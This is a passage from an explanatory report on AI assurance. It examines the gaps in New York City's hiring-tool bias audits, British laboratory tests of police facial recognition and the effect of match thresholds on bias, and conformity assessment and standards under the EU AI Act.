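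The required calculations also leave out age and disability. A video interview tool could mark down everyone with a speech impairment and still show equal rates for men and women. No one has to check robustness either, for instance by testing whether a CV's score drops sharply when the applicant saves the same text in a different file format.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. An auditor may combine data from employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, and an employer using the tool for the first time need not contribute any data. Suppose an employer's 150 male and 150 female applicants have selection rates of 40% and 20%, an impact ratio of 0.5. If the auditor adds 29,700 applicants from other employers, half of them women, and the selection rate among them is 30% for both sexes, the pooled ratio is 0.99. Gerchick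 and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They judged it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools by the vendor HireVue.

When there is too little past data, the auditor may use test data instead, and DCWP has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In some of them, the applicants' scores were randomly generated, so the results gave no information about the tool.

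Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anything from *s*/(*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). With 50 unidentified applicants in the example above, the women's rate could be between 14% and 47%, and their impact ratio between 0.47 and 1.58 if the men's rate stayed at 30%. Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unidentified, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This calculation is deliberately extreme, since it assumes that all the unidentified applicants belong to one group. When the team instead assumed that they resembled the known applicants,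 the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors and employers also make choices that affect the outcome. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may limit the data to one period or region if it discloses this, so it could look at four quarters and submit the one with the best results. The way auditors calculate impact ratios varies too. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.

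An audit is valid for a year, and the guidance does not require an earlier one when the vendor updates the tool. Audit summaries need not give a version number, so when Gerchick and colleagues compared reports from 2023 and 2024, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool was different or because the applicants were. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

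### What students found on 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues ran the first large check on compliance in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a diligent applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both.

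These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. If researchers found no audit for an employer, it might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may also have never heard of the law, posted the report on an obscure page, or paid for an audit and chosen not to post it. The team coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Researchers can count employers that comply, but cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

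Employers often used their discretion to decide that the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that answered the team's questions, 23 said it did not, and another said it avoided using such tools for jobs in the city. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not actually cover its tool. Lawyers told ION Analytics (*NYC AI Audit Law*) that clients had dropped planned audits after the final rules came out, reasoning that people were involved enough in their decisions. About 25 companies had published audits by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

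The published results may also be better than the typical ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in auditing told the researchers that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for audits and then withheld them. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This percentage can be much higher than the percentage of individual ratios below 0.8 because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low.

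### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality and data of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

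DCWP knew of all 32 companies because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found their published audits. DCWP therefore reviewed only employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not detect any that had ignored the law. The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline and found that 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would probably have brought in few complaints, because applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them.

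DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint procedures, stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had interpreted the law to mean that DCWP could not investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could.

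The city's position hardened during 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and staff and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City Council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and in May a council member proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP to handle complaints. Connecticut has drawn on the New York law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027. The Connecticut law requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

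### The case for a cheap public number

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio using only a count of who applied and who advanced. The auditor does not have to inspect the model or understand why it rates one applicant above another, which helps when the vendor won't reveal how its tool works. The ratio also reflects unequal results from any cause, whether biased training data or a badly chosen cut-off. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the law's tests as a minimum set. A small employer can afford these tests more easily than a full study of whether a tool predicts good work.

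The audits have no pass mark, so publishing the results was meant to put pressure on employers and vendors instead. In Wright and colleagues' reconstruction of the reasoning, applicants would avoid unfair tools, vendors would compete to offer fairer products, and employers would fear federal enforcement. Without publication, the EEOC would normally see such figures only after someone complained. Having no pass mark also has advantages. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would fail many fair tools used on small groups, and would give employers a reason to choose whichever data put them just above it.

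Employers with the worst ratios have the most to lose by publishing them. A low figure can help a plaintiff in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines, so lawyers may advise a client to risk the fine. If trained students struggle to find the notice, applicants can't use it to avoid an unfair tool. The federal threat has also weakened because, Burrows reports, the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact.

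Most of these faults lie in how the city collects and publishes the number, and it could fix some of them at little cost. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to DCWP, the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old ones. DCWP could then spot, without waiting for a complaint, an employer that filed one year and not the next. To find employers that never filed because they had decided the law did not apply to them, it would still have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

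## Police facial recognition in Britain

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully in Cardiff. Public bodies in Britain must by law consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and the judges found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to learn whether its software was biased. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential, but that did not excuse the force from checking by other means. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and they set no error rate for it to meet.

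Leonards reports in *Police live facial recognition* that South Wales Police paused live recognition after the legal action. In late 2021 the force and London's Metropolitan Police hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test their software. The results depended heavily on a number the software's user chooses, as with the cut-offs on New York's hiring tools.

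### Scores and thresholds

Facial recognition software compares two pictures of faces and calculates a similarity score. At a passport gate it makes one comparison, between the traveller and the passport photograph. Police use one-to-many search, in which the software compares one face with every picture on a list. Live recognition compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist of wanted people. In retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software searches custody photographs for similar faces.

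The match threshold is the score above which the software reports a possible match. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that return a match anyway. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to return them. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. False positives also become more common as the list grows, because every extra picture is another chance of a lookalike.

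Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, NPL's report on the two forces' software, estimated that 38,000 people walked towards police cameras on London's Oxford Street on one Saturday in July 2022. Suppose that 20 of them had been on a watchlist of 10,000 people. The error rates in the report imply these results:

| Match threshold | Wanted people recognised | Correct alerts | False alerts |
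|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 19 | 25 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 18 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 17 | 5 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 16 | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 16 | Fewer than 2 |

At a threshold of 0.56, a passer-by not on the watchlist has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of triggering an alert, yet more than half of the alerts are wrong. At 0.60, the software's default, about a quarter are wrong. If only two wanted people had walked past, three-quarters of the alerts at 0.60 would have been wrong, even with the software just as accurate. Cutting the watchlist to 1,000 people would remove about nine in ten false alerts.

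### The 2023 study of live recognition

NPL recruited 405 people, mostly film extras and some police cadets, to walk repeatedly past the cameras at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. The testers then ran the footage through NeoFace V4, made by the Japanese company NEC, at thresholds from 0.56 to 0.64. This gave about 4,000 chances to recognise someone on a watchlist and 4,000 chances to match someone wrongly. To produce enough errors to count, they used a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. They then scaled the results down to watchlists of ordinary size.

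At 0.60, with slightly looser face-detection settings than in the table above, the software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black recruits on the list. It recognised 90% of the men and 87% of the women. The rate was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

As the threshold fell, false matches became more common and less evenly spread across ethnic groups. The next table counts the recruits whom the software matched to someone else at least once. White recruits made 45% of the walks past the cameras, Black recruits 29% and Asian recruits 26%.

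| Match threshold | Asian | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mansfield judged the software equitable at 0.60 and above, and recommended that police stay in that range where they could. He counted a system as equitable if the groups' results did not differ, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it was too small to matter in practice. The second criterion makes a favourable verdict more likely in a smaller test, which is less likely to find a significant difference. None of the six recruits with a false match at 0.60 was White. If errors fell evenly on everyone, the chance of that would be only about 3% (0.55⁶), though this figure overstates the evidence because the data suggested the comparison. The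 third criterion supports the verdict more firmly. With a watchlist of 10,000, the estimated false positive rate at 0.60 was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for White men, so few people of any group would face a false alert.

Settings other than the threshold also matter. On the day of the Cardiff deployment, the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras failed. A replacement camera captured smaller faces at worse angles, and the software recognised far fewer people until the testers relaxed its rules for detecting a face.

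South Wales Police used the study to help justify restarting live facial recognition. Its chief constable said the study confirmed that "the way South Wales Police uses the technology" does not discriminate (Perala, 2023). The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the study had confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could mitigate through the software's settings. The two statements are compatible because the chief constable was describing the software at his force's settings, and the biases the campaigners described could appear at others.

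### The test of the national database

NPL had also declared NeoFace equitable for retrospective search, because the software ranked the right person first every time. But NPL tested only searches for people who were in the database. When a suspect isn't in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone else.

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The searches use a different program, FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it and published the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) in December 2025. The testers reused photographs of 401 of the people recruited in 2022 and a database of about 180,000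 custody images. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the false positive rate for each group at five thresholds and the share of people the program missed at the highest threshold.

| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Missed at 0.90 |
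|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

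At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database was about 100 times as likely to return somebody as the same search for a White woman. The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the program missed 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people, with Black men now faring worst.

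In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. National Physical Laboratory testers estimated the demographic mix of people falsely matched if police submitted pictures in proportion to each group's share of arrests. At a match threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top matches but about 7% of arrests, while white men would make up 29% of the wrong top matches and 69% of arrests. The mix in practice would differ because the test database held equal numbers of each group.

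The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. By the scaling rule in Mansfield's study, which is only approximate at high rates, a false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly 20% on the real database.

### A higher threshold, withdrawn after a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used police documents to reconstruct what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

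The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office did disclose that, at the police setting, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In NPL's results, the program reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, the police were using a setting at which about 10% or more of the test searches for Black women who were not in the database wrongly returned a match.

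The case for the lower threshold is that a missed match may leave a rapist free, while a false one does little harm if an officer spots the mistake. The Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every possible match, treat it as intelligence, and look for other evidence before acting. In 2025 police inspectors urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches.

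The published figures do not show how many of the missing leads were correct, so it is unclear how much the police lost. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. In the laboratory, going from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7 of every 99 correct matches. The fall in practice may have been much larger because most of the lost leads were lookalikes, or because the test photographs were sharp and well framed, while images from street cameras and doorbells get lower scores even for the right person. The custody photographs can be poor too. Scotland's biometrics commissioner found a "sizeable portion" of recent ones unusable for matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The police could find out which explanation is closer to the truth by checking a sample of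 the lost leads against the outcomes of the investigations.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that false matches also waste police time. The lack of reported wrongful arrests does not show how many people officers questioned by mistake. Human review is harder than it sounds because the software picks the faces most like the suspect's from 19 million images. NPL did not include the reviewers in its tests, so its figures do not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

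Inspectors have since found weaknesses in those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes the police inspectorate's findings from November. Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and some did too little checking before they acted. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings undercut the claim that review reliably makes up for a low threshold, although they do not establish how often review fails.

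The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could not consider these arguments in 2024. Although it met regularly with the Home Office and police, it heard about the bias only a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### A new algorithm and the American rankings

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no false positives or false negatives for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a lower threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. At a higher threshold of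 7,727, the program recognised 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

This is a much better result than Cognitec's, since police could avoid false positives without missing anyone in the test. But the test included only 401 people, so even with no errors among them, up to about 0.75% of the population could be prone to false matches, at 95% confidence. The share could be higher on a database of millions. The photographers also took the recruits' reference pictures alongside the 2022 deployments, so the faces had no time to age, while a custody photograph may be years old. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and gave no threshold. It said forces could start using it in 2027, a year later than the government had planned.

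The US agency NIST runs the best-known tests of this kind. In its continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on fixed sets of images and ranks them, typically by how many people they miss at the same false positive rate. This is a fair way to compare products, and it can alert buyers to newer versions. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that NIST had recorded improvements in Cognitec's later software while the British database still used a version from 2020. But NIST doesn't certify deployments and can't know which threshold, cameras or watchlist a police force will use. The two British forces already knew from NIST's tests that NeoFace performed well, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*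 (2023), and they hired NPL to learn how it performed in operation.

### The law that Britain is planning

The EU's AI Act has specific rules on biometric systems, but British police still work under a mix of general laws. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks.

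On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a dedicated law. Police would have to use technologies that have undergone rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded on 17 November, when the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how national technical standards would emerge and who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable.

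The Home Office's announcement includes no maximum error rate and no requirement that forces publish the thresholds they use. Unless the law or its code of practice ties approval to a range of settings, a force could cite Idemia's perfect result at a threshold of 3,500 and then run its searches at 2,010. At that lower threshold, about 5% of the test searches for people not in the database returned a false match.

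## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has the kind of dedicated AI law that Britain is planning, but its main requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, says that anyone selling a high-risk AI system must show beforehand that it meets requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and several other matters. For most of these systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

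The Act sets no maximum error rates. European standards are supposed to make its broad wording more exact, but most are unfinished. Partly for that reason, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Classifying a loan model

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The loan model from the first section falls under essential services because it judges whether a person is likely to repay a loan. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs third-party assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

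A system in a listed area can be exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. Software that turns scanned payslips into text might qualify. The loan model can't qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and judging someone's finances from personal data is profiling.

Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring tools need an audit. But a provider that claims the EU exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation removed the provider's short summary of those reasons from the database entry, but national authorities can still request the full assessment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according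 to *EU AI Act* (2026), a June summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

### Requirements without pass marks

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act concern the system, and Article 17 concerns the organisation that builds it.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against thresholds fixed beforehand | Limit wrongful refusals and look for other harms, such as unpayable loans |
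| 10. Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check it for bias | Deal with the missing records of people whom earlier clerks refused |
| 11. Documentation | Describe the system, its data and its tests | Keep a file that an outsider could use to check the results |
| 12. Logs | Record events automatically | Store each recommendation with the model's version number |
| 13. Instructions | Tell deployers about the system's abilities and limits | Warn the bank that the model misreads seasonal incomes |
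| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let a clerk reject a recommendation |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | State the measured error rate and handle blank boxes safely |
| 17. Quality management | Have written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents | Follow a set procedure whenever the firm retrains the model |

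The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page in its online edition of the Act, states that systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but it gives no figures. Under Article 9, the provider chooses its own metrics and thresholds and must set them before testing. Two firms with rival loan models could therefore set limits of 5% and 15% on wrongful refusals and both declare conformity. Each would have to justify its limit as appropriate to the model's purpose and state the model's accuracy in the instructions. A bank could compare the two models only if both firms used the same metric.

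Article 9 also makes a kind of safety testing compulsory. The Act requires a provider to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider that discovered the loan model's fault with blank debt boxes could not ignore it just because its pass mark covered only refusals. It is much less clear how thoroughly the provider has to search for such faults.

### Routes to the CE mark

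The type of system determines who carries out the assessment, according to the European Commission's web page *Article 43*.

| Type of system | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as lending, hiring and exams | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
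| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

A notified body is a third-party assessor that a member state has designated to check products under EU law. In the rules for biometrics, common specifications can substitute for harmonised standards. The Commission can write these specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to produce the standards.

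The loan model's provider assesses itself under Annex VI, which has three steps. First, it checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. Second, it examines the technical documentation to see whether the model meets the requirements in the table. Third, it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the model in use match the documentation. The provider ran its tests during development. In the assessment, it judges whether the results are good enough, and none of the steps is a new test.

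The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE mark, the symbol that manufacturers put on goods such as toys to declare that the goods meet EU law. Once the firm has entered the model in the EU database, it can start selling the model. The firm can reach this point without anyone outside it having run the model or read its documentation, though national authorities can demand the documents later.

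### What a notified body reads and tests

Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the data the provider used for training and testing, but only as far as it needs this for its work. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

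The body can demand the trained model and its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking. This protects trade secrets. Many tests, such as the National Physical Laboratory's on police face recognition, don't need the parameters. Parameters matter more for tests of resistance to deliberate attacks, because they let a tester calculate how each pixel affects a score and so find weaknesses much faster.

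An assessor who starts from the documents relies heavily on what the provider wrote. A provider may report that its face recognition software found 99% of the people on a watchlist without mentioning that the testers used only sharp, well-lit photographs. A good assessor would ask for the photographs or run a new test, but a weak one might accept the figure and could issue the same certificate.

The certificate can include conditions for its validity. For face recognition, a notified body could in principle make the certificate valid only for a range of match thresholds. The British government's announced plans include no such limit. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority, in many cases the data protection regulator, assesses it instead of a notified body chosen by the provider. A provider that applies to a notified body must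 declare that it hasn't made the same application to another, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing product assessment. A notified body that already examines software for reading X-rays under medical device law would also check compliance with Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 regulation made explicit that the notified body must also assess the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, this option is available only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

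### How standards fill in the law

Lawmakers left the technical detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission requests a standard, the committee drafts it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the Commission cites a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may prove compliance without following the standard, but this usually takes more work and carries more legal risk.

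EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management under Article 17, was the first harmonised standard to take effect under the Act. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard's requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector.

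Providers could not simply reuse older management standards. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared Article 17 with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard described in the first section. Neither standard covers a strategy for legal compliance, reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on data, but an organisation can choose which controls to apply, whereas Article 17 requires data procedures.

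EN 18286 covers the provider's processes, not the measured behaviour of its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" for consumers. This is plausible, because a firm with a working procedure for testing and complaints should catch more faults than one without. But the loan model's provider could follow the standard and still not know whether refusing 8% of good borrowers is acceptable.

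The legal effect of citing EN 18286 is not entirely clear. The European Commission's request for the standards describes a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, but not Article 17. The 2026 regulation refers to a presumption that also covers the Act's obligations on providers, which include Article 17. On either reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption of conformity for its system's data, accuracy or human oversight.

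Other standards in the series cover those subjects. CEN and CENELEC have drafts, marked "pr", on risk management (prEN 18228), data sets (prEN 18284), bias (prEN 18283), accuracy and robustness (part of prEN 18229) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). None of these had been cited when EN 18286 became the first to be cited, so none yet gave a presumption of conformity. The standards were originally due in August 2025, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes another draft, prEN 18285, on how to carry out the assessment itself.

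The gap in standards matters most for biometrics. A provider of face recognition software can assess itself only if it has applied standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15, and EN 18286 covers none of those articles. Until standards that do are available, the provider needs a notified body. Citing those standards in the Official Journal could therefore move a whole class of products from third-party assessment to self-assessment, even if the products stay the same.

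Who writes the standards is also contentious. Questions to the Commission about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. If a standard sets an error limit, or lets each provider choose its own, the committee will have decided a question that the EU's elected lawmakers left open.

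### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in two stages. The 2026 regulation moved both.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including lending, hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, lawmakers delayed the requirements because standards and official guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. They also thought that applying the requirements on the original dates would have raised costs too much. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will begin even if the standards are late again.

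There seems to be no reliable count of the notified bodies that member states have designated under the Act, but the regulation's temporary arrangements suggest that there are too few. Notified bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may check AI requirements in those products if they have shown that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a body applied on the last day, the authorities would have about six months to process its application before the requirements for products begin.

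The regulation is also meant to speed up designation. Where a product law allows it, an assessor can submit a single application covering both that law and the AI Act. A new list of codes defines what each assessor is competent to assess. It has 11 codes for product laws, three for biometrics and eight for types of technology. All generative AI shares one code, and AI agents come under another for "emerging" technologies. An assessor can therefore hold the generative AI code without having experience of every kind of system it covers.

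If a company builds an AI system, such as a face recognition service, on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office oversees that system. The Office is responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies. The Act's separate rules for the general-purpose models themselves do not use this certificate system.

Other changes reduce what providers have to assess. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moves out of the Act's ordinary assessment process, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission may also remove AI requirements for other products where the laws covering those products give at least the same protection. Whether overall protection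 stays the same will depend on how strictly the Commission compares those laws with the Act.

A system already on sale when the requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a firm that sells one copy of its loan model on 1 December 2027 could keep selling that design without an assessment. Companies therefore do not have to withdraw products as soon as the requirements begin, but they also have a reason to launch before the deadline and to delay improvements that would end the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

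### Changes after approval

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. The body must also audit the provider's quality management system periodically, and may run more tests on the certified systems during these audits. The loan model has no certificate because its provider carried out the assessment itself. The model's declaration of conformity has no expiry date, but the provider must keep it up to date.

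An assessed system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as either a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and affects compliance with the requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Selling the loan model to insurers to price life cover would clearly count. Retraining it on new data is harder to classify without testing the model again. Recital 128 of the Act is broader than the definition and covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but it doesn't override the law's articles.

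A provider with a certificate must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses itself makes that decision alone and has a clear incentive to classify an update as minor.

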